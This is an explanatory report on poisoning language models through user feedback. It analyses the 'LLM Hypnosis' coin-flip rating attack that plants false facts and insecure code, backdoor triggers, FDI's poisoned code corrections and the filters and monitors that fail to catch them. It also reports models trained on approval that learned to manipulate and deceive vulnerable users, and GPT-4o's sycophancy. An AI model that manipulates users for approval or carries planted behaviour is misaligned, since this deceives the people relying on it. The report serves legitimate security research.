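A provider could check each query before training on it. Qwen3Guard, an open filter, flagged all 100 attack sequences before the final request, typically around the sixth or seventh query. This result does not show how often the filter flags harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues also did not write their sequences to evade the filter. An attacker who tried to evade it might lose the benefit of the training updates, because two other kinds of attack that mostly avoid openly harmful queries did not consistently benefit from those updates.

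The other defence Feng and colleagues tried monitors the weights. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model. The detector checks whether the updates have lowered the model's perplexity on a fixed set of 100 harmful answers, which would suggest that its safety training had weakened. On Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Recalibrating the detector did not help. When they applied the check after every update, it flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of 400 harmless sessions, so it could not distinguish between them. The detector is designed to measure a general change, but each attack had mainly changed the model's response to one request.

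In this design, the service discards the adapter when the session ends, so the effect outlasts the message but not the conversation. The attacker gets a more reliable jailbreak, but other users are unaffected. The effect would last longer if a service kept each user's adapter between sessions, and it could reach other people if users shared an adapter, but Feng and colleagues tested neither. They built their own service around fairly small open models, and it is not established that any major product learns this way.

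## How does a user's rating reach the model's weights?

A rating can influence the next version of a model only if the company keeps the rating, trains on it and decides the resulting model is good enough to release. Companies describe what they collect in their privacy documents, but much less is public about how they train on it.

### What a click sends to the company

Suppose a user asks an assistant which olive oil to buy, likes the answer and clicks the thumbs-up button. The company stores the rating with the question and answer, and often with the whole conversation, because the rating is useless without the text it refers to.

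Rating an answer can create an exception to a user's privacy settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who use ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can opt out of training, but if they later rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Gemini users can keep new chats out of training by turning off Keep Activity. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), however, anyone who then submits feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files.

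Anthropic asks users of its consumer products to choose whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, which protects privacy but could make it harder to notice later that hundreds of ratings came from one account.

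It is less clear whether Meta trains on users' ratings, though it probably collects them and allows itself to do so. Meta trains on people's interactions with its AI features and says that labels in its training data may include "human ratings", but does not say whose. In its notice about business chats, Meta tells users that it may use their feedback to improve its AI. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) also lists feedback among the interactions that Meta collects under its revised privacy policy.

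| Company and consumer products | Trains on ordinary chats | May train on a rated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, Codex | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic: Claude, Claude Code | If the user allows it | Yes, with no stated exception for users who refused training |
| Google: Gemini | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Yes, even with Keep Activity off |
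| Meta: Meta AI | Yes | Probably, but Meta does not describe how |

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. In 2024, Meta offered no opt-out outside Brazil and Europe, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), although users could delete a conversation to keep it out of future training. Meta's policy may have changed since.

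OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations by default. At Anthropic a rating is again an exception, so an employee who clicks the rating button can release the conversation for training. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the button off for everyone on the plan.

Programmers using coding tools respond to a suggestion by keeping or deleting it, as well as by rating it. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on a user's full Codex environment, and Anthropic's consumer training setting covers Claude Code sessions. Neither company explains on its training-data page whether it treats a deleted suggestion as disapproval.

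All these settings help people keep their data out of training, but they don't stop an attacker, who wants to be included and won't opt out.

### Filtering and mixing

Before training, OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its data, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. These measures are meant to protect privacy, so they are not designed to remove a false claim about olive oil, which contains nothing personal.

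Human review is a bigger obstacle to an attacker. At Google, trained reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. If a reviewer corrects a false answer that a user approved, Google can train on the correction instead. A company could also check the ratings for suspicious patterns.

The surviving ratings are only a small part of what shapes the next model. The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, more sycophantic. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers, as it did with InstructGPT, and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals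 matters a great deal, but OpenAI does not disclose it.

A California law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that users provide or generate among the company's sources, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies the specific datasets it uses. The companies also do not seem to publish how many ratings they receive, how many they discard or how long a rating waits before training.

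### From an approval to a higher probability

A company can train on ratings indirectly by using them to build a reward model, a second model like the one that scored InstructGPT's answers. The olive oil rating then affects the assistant only through what the reward model learned from it. If the reward model learned that users like confident product recommendations, the assistant may start confidently recommending frying pans too.

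OpenAI's account fits this method, because its models generate new answers during reinforcement learning that no user has rated, so some program must use old ratings to score them. OpenAI does not describe that program.

A company can also train directly on the answers that users rated. KTO does this with single approvals and disapprovals. In the form that Hillel and colleagues use, training tries to reduce the average, over all rated answers, of

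L(KTO) = 1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] ),

where

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The rating f is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy the developer makes before tuning. So r is zero at the start and grows as the answer becomes more likely.

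z₀(x) is the average of r over the answers the model in training would give to x. It equals the KL divergence between the two models for that prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. KTO treats z₀ as a fixed number within each training step. σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a strength parameter that the developer chooses. This version leaves out the original method's option to weight approvals and disapprovals differently.

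DPO needs a pair of answers to the same prompt. If the user preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that pair is

L(DPO) = −log σ( β [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] ).

Training reduces this loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO suits the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT sometimes shows its users, while KTO suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

A toy example shows what one approval does under KTO. Suppose the model can give only two answers to the olive oil question, recommending brand A with probability p = 20% and brand B with probability 80%. The developer has set β to 0.1, and a user approves an answer that recommends A. The model is still identical to the reference model, so r and z₀ are both zero and the loss is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5.

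Training now changes the model in the direction that reduces the loss. It is easiest to follow this with the log-odds of A, s = log [p / (1 − p)], which start at −1.386. The slope of the loss is

dL/ds = −β × σ(0) × [1 − σ(0)] × (1 − p) = −0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.02.

The slope is negative, so raising s reduces the loss. If the step size is 10, s rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 to −1.186, which makes the new probability of A

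1 / (1 + e^1.186) = 23.4%.

A disapproval would have lowered it to 17.0%. Ten steps on the same approval would raise it to about 55%. With the same step size, one DPO comparison in which the user preferred A to B would raise it to 29.2%. That does not make DPO easier to attack, because developers choose the step size separately for each method.

A larger strength parameter, β, makes the first push stronger, but the push also fades sooner. With z₀ at 0 and β at 1, the push from an approval has halved by the time the answer is about six times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β at 0.1, the push doesn't halve until the answer is about 45 million times as likely. That large an increase is impossible in the toy example but possible for a long answer, because its exact wording may start with a minuscule probability. A small β therefore lets ratings move the model further from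 where it began.

In a real model, training slightly changes a huge number of weights, which the model also uses to answer other questions. A user who approves one sentence about olive oil can therefore change what the model writes when someone asks for a salad dressing. Preference tuning is useful because of this effect, and an attacker would exploit it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not said publicly whether they train on users' ratings with KTO or DPO. Experiments with these methods show what direct training on ratings can do, but the effect could be weaker or different if a company uses a reward model and several competing signals.

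### Tests, release and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trained model still has to pass tests before its public release. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it runs a candidate model on large sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and checks its safety. It then runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the current model.

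Users' ratings help train the candidate model. Later ratings also help decide whether everyone gets it, because the A/B test relies partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Ratings given during the test do not change any weights.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many smaller changes. Meta adds new data continuously but does not say when that data reaches the model people use. Anthropic and Google do not seem to publish a schedule.

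An OpenAI update to GPT-4o is the best public evidence that ratings can change a deployed model. The version released on 24 and 25 April 2025 was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

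Before the release, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched it. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

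This was not an attack. OpenAI blamed its own training decisions and did not mention hostile users. People had presumably just given good ratings to answers they liked.

The episode leaves little doubt that ratings reach the weights. OpenAI says it trained on them, and its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. It is much less clear how much of the damage the ratings caused, because the same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

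The change was also a broad shift in the model's manner, which many users' ratings could push in the same direction. It is therefore little evidence of whether one person could plant a particular false claim. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, but such a test would not catch a narrower change, such as the model recommending the wrong brand of olive oil.

### When approval rewards manipulation

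In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to get as much positive feedback as possible from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users, targeting those most vulnerable to it.

This targeting makes the problem hard to find with ordinary tests. If a model treats most people well and manipulates a few who reward it for doing so, its average rating may look excellent. A tester who does not resemble those few may never see the behaviour.

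Williams and colleagues also tried letting outside annotators veto answers that users had approved. This reduced or removed the harmful behaviour in some settings, but made it more sophisticated and harder to detect in others. The veto may have penalised only the manipulation that annotators recognised, leaving the model free to learn subtler kinds.

As with GPT-4o, the problem arose without an attack. The simulated users approved responses that pleased them, and training reinforced those responses. Because the models are now old and the users were simulated, we can't infer from the experiment how often current assistants behave this way. But it shows that honest ratings can lead to bad results, so removing dishonest ones would not make training on ratings safe.

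### What users notice and model judges miss

Given these problems, a company might prefer to have another language model rate the answers. Model judges cost little, and an answer doesn't have to flatter them to get a good rating. But users often have information that a judge lacks. A programmer who has just run a piece of code knows that it crashed, whereas a judge may be given only the code.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a user's complaint helps a model improve an answer. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained, and asked models to improve the answer with or without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% with it and 26% without.

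These figures probably overstate how much the feedback helps. The automatic grader checked whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The grader also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on a sample of these cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

In a second, more convincing test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted known errors into good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and had a model write the feedback. The grader agreed with people much more closely here (kappa = 0.81). Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. Even feedback that said only that something was wrong added 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

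Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which of the two answers was better. For the real conversations, the judge chose the fixed answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. The remaining cases were not all votes for the unfixed answer, because the judge could also declare a tie. The judges seem to favour improvements in style and overlook errors that the model could not have found by itself.

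If this holds more generally, a company that relied only on model judges would throw away many useful corrections, which is a good reason to keep collecting feedback from users. The same weakness makes that feedback hard to check, because a judge that cannot recognise honest corrections is unlikely to be much better at recognising dishonest ones.

The study is only indirect evidence about thumbs ratings. Its real users wrote remarks, which carry more information than a click, and the models used them to revise an answer without any training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. They also found that only 47.9% of the real complaints would be useful to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who wants a vegan version of a pasta recipe has a fair complaint, but someone else asking for the recipe may want it with bacon.

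### Hostile users and Microsoft's Tay

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately using ratings to change a commercial language model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a hostile rating looks like any other, the company may never notice it, and a successful attacker has little reason to announce it. Hillel and colleagues described such targeted manipulation as under-explored even in research.

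The best-known case of users making a chatbot behave badly is Microsoft's Tay, which predates today's language models. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

How much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users is disputed, though people often cite it as a bot that learned racism from the public. Some of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat a sentence, which requires no learning. Other offensive posts were not direct repetitions and may have drawn on earlier conversations. Microsoft has not published enough about the system to settle the matter. Tay's users attacked it with messages, not ratings, so the case mainly shows how quickly a crowd will try to corrupt a public chatbot when people think it learns from them.

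## Can one user change a model for everyone by rating its answers?

One user could probably change a small model if its developer tuned it directly on ratings, but nobody has shown this for a commercial assistant. The main evidence is *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper by researchers at MIT and IBM, first released in July 2025. Hillel and colleagues cut "to All Users" from the end of its subtitle when they revised it in 2026, but they still claim in the abstract that one user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes". Bhagwat, one of the two lead authors, lists it as a poster at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

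### A coin flip between two sentences

The attacker in this study has only an ordinary user's access, so the model writes every answer that the company later trains on. The attacker wants other people who ask a target prompt, such as "What is a wag?", to receive a poisoned response. In the main example, that response describes the wag as an animal from the African jungle, though no such animal exists.

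A model asked about wags will not mention the animal, so at first the attacker has nothing to approve. The attacker could tell the model to repeat the false sentence, but approving the result would achieve almost nothing, because the model was already practically certain to write the sentence after that instruction and training could hardly make that more likely.

Hillel and colleagues therefore have the attacker give the model two sentences and ask it to pick one at random, for instance by flipping a coin. In one published example, the false sentence describes the jungle animal and the true one describes Wag, an app for finding dog walkers. The attacker approves the answer if the model picks the sentence about the animal and disapproves if it picks the one about the app.

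The attack prompt should resemble the target prompt so that what the model learns from one carries over to the other. The attacker can make them more alike by putting the target question after the coin-flip instruction. Varying the wording of the random choice also raised success in open-ended answers by about 2.5%, but made no significant difference in multiple-choice tests.

A language model can't flip a real coin, and its choices can be uneven. When Hillel and colleagues tried the method, GPT-5 gave the poisoned response 43% of the time, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. The judge counted any answer that contained the false statement, even alongside correct information, so Zephyr's figure may include answers that gave both sentences. GPT-5 was used only in this step, so the experiment shows that a much stronger model will go along with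 the coin flip, but it didn't test what such a model would learn from the ratings.

### Why an even chance works best

Suppose the model answers the attack prompt with either the false sentence, with probability p, or the true one, with probability 1 − p, and the attacker rates every answer. As in the olive oil example, the log-odds of the false sentence, s = log [p / (1 − p)], are easiest to follow.

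When s rises slightly, log p rises by 1 − p times as much and log (1 − p) falls by p times as much. At the start of KTO training, every rating pushes with the same strength on the log-probability of the answer it refers to. Approving the false sentence therefore raises s by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and disapproving of the true sentence raises it by an amount proportional to p. Since the false sentence comes up with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p, the expected push from one rated answer is proportional to

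p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

| Chance of the false sentence | Push from approving it | Push from disapproving of the true one | Expected push per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 43% (GPT-5) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 47% (Qwen) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 68% (Zephyr) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The expected push is greatest when each sentence has a 50% chance and falls to zero when either is certain. It changes little near 50%, so the attacker doesn't need to adjust the prompt until the odds are exactly even. Zephyr's lopsided odds still give 87% of the maximum.

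This makes an even chance the best choice for someone who wants the most from each prompt, but a less likely sentence gets more from each rating. Approving a sentence with a 1% chance pushes nearly twice as hard as approving one with a 50% chance, though the attacker would need about 100 attempts to see it once. That might suit someone who can send prompts freely and wants to give few ratings, perhaps to avoid notice.

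Hillel and colleagues give a correct informal condition, that the poisoned response should have a reasonable chance of appearing but should not be certain. They also write that the attack maximises the training signal by choosing prompts for which the initial reward is near zero, but this doesn't explain why the coin flip is effective. The reward, r, measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, so it starts at exactly zero for every prompt and every answer, including prompts on which the attack would fail.

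The formula describes only how the model's answer to the attack prompt changes. The attacker wants to change what the model writes when somebody else asks the target question without mentioning a coin, and only an experiment can show how much of the change carries over.

### Two hundred poisoned examples in a set of 2,000

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Hillel and colleagues made a training set of 2,000 rated examples. They poisoned 200 of these (10%) and took the other 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, to stand in for honest users' feedback. They trained an adapter on the mixture using KTO, with the strength parameter β set to 0.1. One pass through the examples in batches of 33 took about 61 updates and less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

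In the main test, the model chose between a false statement about the wag and a harmless one.

| Poisoned examples in training | False statement chosen |
|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 5% |
| Coin flip | 51% |
| Coin flip followed by the target question | 65% |
| Target question alone, with the false answer inserted | 97% |

The last row assumes privileged access. Hillel and colleagues included it to find out the most that preference tuning could achieve. The result shows that such tuning can change a model's factual knowledge as well as its tone and style, contrary to an earlier assumption.

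The rows for ordinary users need to be compared with chance, because a model guessing between two options would choose the false statement half the time. Zephyr almost always rejected the falsehood before the attack. The coin flip alone made it choose the falsehood about half the time, and adding the target question made it moderately prefer the falsehood. That is still a large change for 200 ratings.

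The test may also have been somewhat too easy. The settings in the paper's appendix show one file of invented facts supplying both training examples and test options, although the text also describes a split between training and test data. If the two overlapped, the model sometimes had to choose between a sentence it had just been trained to prefer and one it had not, so it only had to recognise a familiar sentence, which is easier than applying a new fact.

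Training on the false facts barely harmed the model's other abilities. On TinyMMLU, a short version of a standard multi-subject exam, Zephyr scored 63.2% before the attack with privileged access and 62.9% after it. A company that compared only general exam results before a release would have no reason to suspect an attack.

### False headlines

Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack with four invented financial news stories, including a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency Federal Reserve rate increase of 1.5 percentage points. After training, the model chose the false story in 80.7% of multiple-choice tests, a higher rate than with the wag.

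People trade on financial news, so this result sounds more alarming than the one about an imaginary animal, but it does not show that the attack can overturn something a model has learned. The published example about the Federal Reserve pairs the false headline with a general sentence about the Fed's tools for managing the economy. The two sentences could both be true, so a model can choose the headline without contradicting anything it learned. Its training data also can't show whether something happened last week, and may give it little basis for rejecting the headline.

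A fairer test of whether ratings can overwrite knowledge would use a settled fact, such as the capital of France, and offer the correct answer as the alternative to the false one. The attack would probably be harder, because the model has seen the correct answer many thousands of times.

### When nobody offers the false answer

People who ask an assistant about the wag don't normally supply two candidate answers, so Hillel and colleagues also asked the model open questions and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers contained the false claim. The ordinary user's attack mostly failed on these questions. The highest success rate for false facts was 16%, and to reach it an attacker would have to supply half of the training set (5,000 of 10,000 examples).

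A model can choose a statement 65% of the time in one test and hardly ever write it in another, partly because a two-option test leaves out everything else the model might write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks what a wag is. Before the attack, the model describes the animal 0.1% of the time, describes the app 2% of the time, and gives one of thousands of other answers the rest of the time. A test that compares only the animal and the app gives the animal 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%. Training then raises the animal to 1% and lowers the app to 0.5%. The animal's share in the two-option test rises to 1 / 1.5, or about 67%, but someone who asks the open question has only a 1% chance of reading about it.

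This cannot be the whole explanation, because privileged access gave 93% in open answers, so KTO can make a false answer dominant. The difference is in the training prompts. With privileged access, the model trained on the plain question, which is also the question used in the open-answer test. In the coin-flip examples, it saw two sentences and learned which one to pick. A multiple-choice test also requires picking between two sentences, so it resembles the attack much more closely than an open question does. Zephyr may have learned to choose the animal sentence when it is offered without learning much about wags.

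For many attackers, this difference decides whether the method is useful. The olive oil seller wants the assistant to name one brand when a customer asks for a salad dressing, so the attack loses most of its value if the customer has to mention the brand first. It would be more useful against people who ask the assistant to compare two named brands, because their question already includes the brand.

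The success rates for open answers depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which seems to have been reliable. Hillel and colleagues report that it agreed with people in every case they reviewed. They had already used earlier disagreements to improve its instructions, so the perfect agreement is slightly weaker evidence of reliability, but judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 16% and 93%.

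### Insecure code in ordinary answers

The attack worked far better with code. The target prompt asked for a short Python program that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange. The poisoned response was a working program with one setting changed so that it did not check the server's security certificate. Without this check, the program cannot tell the exchange from an impostor who has intercepted the connection. After the attack, the insecure setting appeared in 60% of open answers.

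There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. First, the attack prompt for code begins with the ordinary request, and the model answers with a complete program instead of copying one of two supplied sentences, so the training examples look much more like what happens when another user asks for help. Second, the poisoned part is very short. The model only has to add a setting that programmers sometimes use for legitimate reasons, such as testing a server on their own machine, rather than produce a new fact about the world.

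If this is right, ratings are better suited to shifting choices the model already makes than to teaching it something new. An attacker could then do more harm by encouraging a habit than by teaching a false fact, with habits such as an insecure default, a preference for one software library or a tendency to leave out a warning. But the evidence is thin because Hillel and colleagues tested only one kind of insecure code.

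The person affected may also be less likely to notice insecure code than a false claim. They can look up whether a wag lives in the jungle, but an insecure program runs normally and gives the expected result. Automatic code checkers do look for this particular setting, so a careful programmer would probably catch it before it did any damage.

### Weak results with DPO

The results so far all come from training with KTO. In the revised paper, Hillel and colleagues add an experiment with DPO and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the training method, but their figures support only a much weaker claim. After DPO, the model chose the false statement in 11% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 5% of open answers. If the model started from the same 5% as in the main experiment, the attack raised the multiple-choice rate by six percentage points, compared with 60 under KTO.

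The two-answer model gives no reason to expect such a gap. Suppose a company shows the attacker two independent answers to the coin-flip prompt and asks which is better. The comparison helps the attacker only if one answer is false and the other true, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Each such pair gives the same initial push whatever p is, so a p of 50% is best for DPO too. With equal values of β, the expected push per answer is the same as under KTO. When p is 50%, a useful pair pushes four times as hard as the average KTO rating, but half of all pairs are useless and each pair takes two answers.

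*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) later reported similar difficulty with DPO, even though the attacker had more control. In one experiment, 10% of the training pairs were meant to teach a model to speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The attacker controlled both answers in each pair, which requires privileged access. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on Pythia and 7% on Qwen, both open models. The trained preference carried over only partly to the models' answers to new prompts.

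The explanation suggested there is that DPO rewards a model for preferring one answer to another but does not directly make the preferred answer likely. Training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. This could explain the 5% that Hillel and colleagues found in open answers. It does not fit their 11% in multiple choice well, because a multiple-choice test measures the relative preference that DPO is supposed to teach.

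The cause may be more mundane, such as a step size that was too small. One experiment isn't enough to tell whether DPO resists the attack or this training run was weak, so the result is not a good reason for a company to switch from KTO to DPO for safety.

### Sampled answers and scripted ones

The attack is interesting because the user supposedly never writes the training answers. Hillel and colleagues say several times that the model always produces them, but their description of how they built the training set contradicts this.

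According to the appendix, another language model wrote the false statements after being told to invent details about the wag. A script then built each training example by picking a question, choosing approval or disapproval, and attaching a false or harmless answer to match. The experiment thus simulated the records that a live session might have left, without having Zephyr flip a coin 200 times while somebody rated the results.

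This shortcut is fairly harmless for the wag and the headlines, because the attack prompt contains both sentences word for word and the separate test showed that models write the false one about half the time. A real session would probably have produced similar but messier text. A model might give the result of the coin flip before the sentence or write both sentences, and approving such an answer would reinforce the extra words too.

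The shortcut matters more for code, where the model writes a whole program that is not in the prompt. According to the appendix, the model itself wrote the safe programs, but the appendix does not say this about the insecure ones. If someone else wrote them, the attacker had more than ordinary-user access in this part of the experiment. This part also produced the best result in open answers.

Scripting also means that the main experiment did not test the argument for an even chance. The formula 2p(1 − p) assumes that the model's own choices determine how many approvals and disapprovals the attacker can give. A script fixes those numbers in advance. If half the poisoned examples are approvals of the false sentence and half are disapprovals of the true one, the average push is

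½(1 − p) + ½p = ½,

which is the same for every p. The derivation still holds for a real attacker. But the measured success rates would not have revealed a badly balanced coin, because the script had already balanced the examples.

A script supplied the answers in all three conditions. The difference between 65% and 97% in the comparison with privileged access therefore mostly reflects the presence of the coin-flip instruction in the prompt, not the effect of letting the model write the answers. A real attacker might do somewhat worse than 65%, since some of the model's answers would be unusable.

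### Figures that changed between versions

The paper exists in several versions that conflict, most importantly on how many honest ratings the attack can overcome. The July 2025 version reports a 73% success rate with 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, a ratio of 1:10. The revision reports the same 73% at a ratio of 1:100. That would mean either 100,000 ordinary examples for 1,000 poisoned ones, or only 100 poisoned examples for 10,000 ordinary ones.

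The first version gives both counts, so one to ten seems the safer reading. Hillel and colleagues also write in the revision that the attack still works when honest feedback outnumbers hostile feedback by "orders of magnitude". One to ten is only one order of magnitude, so it would be better to wait for the underlying data before relying on the stronger claim.

The two versions also describe the mix of poisoned and ordinary data in the code experiment differently, so it is hard to say how much hostile feedback was needed for the 60%.

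Hillel and colleagues give another set of figures on their workshop poster. There, false news succeeds in 86.7% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 80.7% in the paper. For open answers, the success rates on the poster are 11% for the wag and 8% for false news, both with a large volume of training data. These two figures may come from different runs than the paper's 16%, in which case they would not contradict it. All three support the same conclusion about open answers.

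The revised paper's abstract covers both KTO and DPO, but its limitations section still includes a statement that the analysis dealt only with KTO. None of this suggests that the basic effect is unreal, but the exact percentages deserve less trust than the large differences between conditions, such as the one between multiple-choice and open answers.

### What "to all users" would require

Part of the original subtitle's claim about reach follows from users sharing the same weights. If a company tunes those weights on poisoned ratings and releases the result, everyone gets the changed model. That part needs no experiment, and Hillel and colleagues did not run one on a deployed product. They say they informed major providers of the problem and acknowledge that companies may already filter out such feedback.

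It is less clear whether one person could do this. At one a minute, a person could submit two hundred ratings in under three and a half hours. But in the main experiment those ratings made up a tenth of the training set, and no real company has so few users. (Whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more is a separate question.) The company would also have to keep the ratings and train on them directly with a method like KTO, which no major provider has confirmed doing.

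The honest ratings in the experiment could dilute the attack but did not oppose it. They came from UltraFeedback, which covers many subjects but presumably not an animal that the researchers made up. If an assistant began telling people that interest rates had jumped, some of them would click thumbs down, and later training would push against the false claim. An attacker should therefore expect the least resistance on subjects that hardly anyone asks about, where success also reaches the fewest people. Insecure code may be an exception, because many people ask for code and few would notice the flaws.

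The experiments also don't show how long the effect would last. Hillel and colleagues tested the model after training it, but didn't continue to train it on new, honest feedback as a company would. The change is stored in the model's weights, so it lasts beyond the end of a conversation, but it may or may not survive the next update.

So the subtitle described what would happen if every other condition favored the attacker, and dropping "to All Users" was a sensible correction. The abstract should have been corrected too. A stronger experiment would be feasible, since the study's runs took about 265 hours of processor time in total. It would use a current open model, collect answers the model itself had written, include honest ratings of the same question, and ask open questions again after another round of training.

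## How many poisoned examples does it take, and with what access?

In several experiments, a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to change a model's behavior, but most of the attackers could do more than rate responses. Most also taught the model to react to a secret word, which is easier than teaching it a false answer to an ordinary question.

Researchers call the secret word a trigger, and they call the behaviour it activates a backdoor. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a company's usual tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also includes attacks that need no trigger because the model misbehaves on unaltered questions. The coin-flip attack is one of these, since people who ask about wags type nothing unusual.

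### Users who send prompts or correct code

An attacker may not need to rate any answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack in which hostile users only write prompts. The company trains on its users' prompts, the model writes the answers, and a reward model scores them. The attackers look for prompts that produce toxic answers with high scores, or add a prefix optimised to steer the answer.

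When these prompts made up 1% of the data, the trained model's toxicity score was up to twice as high if a chosen word appeared in the prompt. Even a doubled score can still be low, so it is hard to say how much harm this would do. Chen and colleagues call such an attack "potentially inevitable" wherever companies train on users' prompts, regardless of the reward model. That seems too strong, because an attacker can find toxic answers with high scores only if the reward model mistakenly gives them high scores.

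Coding tools can give users much more control. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied tools that learn from whether programmers accept a suggestion and how they correct it. Users write the corrections, so a company that trains on them lets anyone with an account write training answers, which would take privileged access in a chat product. The attacker opens some accounts, agrees to share data, uses a script to submit unfinished programs and "corrects" the suggestions into harmful code.

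Sun and colleagues tested poisoned feedback on two systems they had built from published designs. One stored users' corrections and copied similar examples into later prompts. Instructions hidden in the examples made GPT-3.5 suggest dangerous commands and spam, although its weights never changed. The other system kept training a code-completion model on feedback. A small number of crafted samples taught it to suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious libraries. The tests show a weakness in these designs, but not that any commercial tool shares it.

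Some coding tools discard feedback that contains syntax errors or changes a suggestion too much. An attacker can discover these filtering rules by submitting several groups of samples, each obeying different rules, and checking which group affects the next version.

To check whether the whole attack worked, the attacker asks the updated tool N questions. If the harmful code never appears, the attack's success rate could still be 1/N or higher, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it must be lower. At a rate of exactly 1/N, the attacker would see no harmful code in N attempts about 37% of the time, and would need about 3N attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing any.

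### Annotators who reverse labels

Companies also pay annotators to compare answers, and a hostile annotator can mark the worse answer as the better one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early attack on such feedback, usually known as RankPoison (2024), which manipulated a model through corrupted human rankings.

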